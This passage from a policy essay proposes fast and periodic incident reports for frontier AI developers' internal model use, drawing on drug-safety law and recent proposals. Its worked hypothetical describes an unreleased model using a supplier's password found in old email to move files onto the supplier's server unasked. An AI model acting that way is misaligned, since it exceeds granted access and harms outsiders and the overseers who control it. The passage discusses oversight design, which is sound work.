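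Evidence from cybersecurity gives some support for legal protection. Experts convened by a government task force concluded in CISA (2025) that limiting legal liability was the most effective way to get companies to share information about risks in their supply chains. But they were considering companies that share information about other companies. Persuading a company to report its own failure is harder, so GovAI's plan to test safe harbours before adopting them widely is sensible.

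Moran's bill allows fines of up to $2 million and counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. Suppose, as before, that reporting a finding would cost a developer $20 million and that the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a finding it hides. After 100 days, the maximum fine would be $200 million, so hiding the finding would cost $20 million on average, the same as reporting it. After that, hiding it would cost more, whereas under a single $1 million fine it would always cost less.

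### Regular reports on internal use

An urgent report describes one event, and an official needs background to judge it. Two papers from 2026 propose regular reports that could provide that background.

Delaney and colleagues want a developer to report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house. The report should contain a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that using the model is acceptably safe. The developer considers whether the model could cause serious harm, whether it shows any inclination to do so, and whether the company's controls would leave it an opportunity. The developer then considers the same three questions about a malicious employee.

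If something significantly undermines the safety case, the developer has 14 days to send a full update. Otherwise it reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one. Delaney and colleagues set a deliberately low threshold for listing strange behaviour. They also ask developers to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain why they left any evidence out.

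Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, concentrate on the contents. They list questions about a model's abilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's rules for it. They would give priority to four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the model's abilities differ from those of the company's public models?
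- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to the company's training process does a human expert review?

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Unlike Delaney and colleagues, they would have companies report new sensitive uses even when the existing safety case covers the risk.

These reports would serve much the same purpose as a drug sponsor's annual report, which collects the expected reactions and running totals that urgent reports leave out. They would also give officials background similar to the file that FDA already holds when a safety report arrives. If a company stated in its last report that a model could not get past the company's network controls, and the model then does, the official can see at once that the incident is serious. A three-month interval suits AI better than a year because the models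 change quickly.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may find the reports hard to check, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because false statements would stay on record. This is too optimistic, since a record exposes a false statement only if someone later learns the truth. Outside assessment, which they also mention, is a better safeguard. METR, for example, has assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models.

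### Objections to a reporting duty

**Trivial reports could make the important ones harder to notice.** Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 ends in a near miss. If each near miss needed its own report, that developer alone would send 100 a day, more than FDA's cancer office received from all its sponsors. The developer could instead report most near misses as totals, which would also show whether they were becoming more common.

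**Small developers may struggle with the paperwork.** In comments on federal guidance for AI agents, a trade group for app developers warned that rules written for giant companies could shut out small ones (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). The FRONTIER Act exempts almost every small company from its requirements for safety frameworks and audits, which apply only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

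Size is an imperfect guide to danger, however. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power overlook how independently an agent works, what tools it has and where people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that officials be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. This is backwards, because as training becomes more efficient, developers need less computing power to build equally capable models. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department choose models by their abilities. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the department would consult developers to avoid unnecessary burdens.

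**Reports could leak.** Delaney and colleagues would use a separate confidential annex for details of how a company guards against its own staff, because a malicious employee could exploit them. Charnock and colleagues would publish short summaries and send the rest to regulators or trusted evaluators over secure channels. Moran's bill exempts reports from public records laws. None of these measures would stop a determined spy, so officials should collect only the technical detail they will use.

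**Companies may stop looking for problems.** A developer that never searches its logs has little to report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk when companies must publish findings about their internal rules and practices. Confidential reports would reduce the risk, but they can still lead to awkward questions from a regulator. A better response is to require developers to report how thoroughly they searched.

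### An illustration: one rule with two tiers

The illustrative rule below combines parts of these proposals with parts of drug law. It applies to any model in training, testing or internal use at a developer that the government has designated because of what its models can do.

| | Fast report | Periodic report |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Significant uninstructed actions that reach outsiders, or that disable or deceive the developer's monitoring; the same actions if only luck prevented them; findings that would lead a careful developer to suspend a model or test | All other control incidents and near misses, as totals |
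| Due | 72 hours after an employee or outside tester knows which model was involved and roughly what it did; fuller report after 15 days | Every 90 days |
| Contains | Basic facts, steps taken so far, similar earlier incidents | Number of tasks, number of records searched and how, changes to the model and its access, behaviour expected in the next period |
| Goes to | One federal office, and anyone affected | The same office |

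The developer must preserve the model version, its instructions and its logs as soon as it discovers an incident. If its own monitoring system marks an alert as urgent, the alert legally counts as read after three days. The office can inspect the records and suspend a model's use. A report is not an admission, and courts cannot accept it as proof of fault.

Suppose that on Tuesday 2 March 2027, a company asks an unreleased model to free up space on a full server. The model finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's computer and moves the company's files there. Nobody told it to use the password, and it damages nothing. An urgent alert appears on Friday 5 March, and an engineer reads it on Monday 8 March.

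The first report is due on 11 March. It states what the model did and that the company has cut off the model's access to old emails, but does not explain the model's behavior. The supplier hears the same day and changes its password. If the engineer had ignored the alert until April, the report would still have been due on 11 March.

The fuller report is due on 23 March. By then the company has repeated the task 1,000 times on copies of its systems, and the model has used the password 12 times, so the behaviour is uncommon but recurs.

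The periodic report follows on 31 March. In the past 90 days the model carried out 60,000 tasks and came across other people's passwords in 400 of them. On four of those occasions (1 per cent) it tried to use a password, close to the 1.2 per cent rate in the repeats. The company's network filter blocked three attempts. The attempt on 2 March got through because the supplier was on a list of approved addresses.

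The office learned of the three blocked attempts only through the periodic report, and without the fast report the supplier would have waited until the end of March to change its password. With both reports, the office can let the work continue on condition that the company removes stray passwords and shortens the list of approved addresses. It can also warn other developers without naming the company.

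The rule's weak point is the word "significant". If the model had signed the company up for the supplier's newsletter, it would also have contacted an outsider without being told to, but a 72-hour report would be a waste of time. The office would have to publish examples, as the FDA does, and some companies would still interpret them in their own favor.

A company could also search its records badly. If staff read 500 of the 60,000 tasks at random, they would have about a 97 per cent chance of missing all four attempts, and the company could truthfully report that it had found none. But the report would show that the company had read fewer than one task in 100, and the office could order a proper search.
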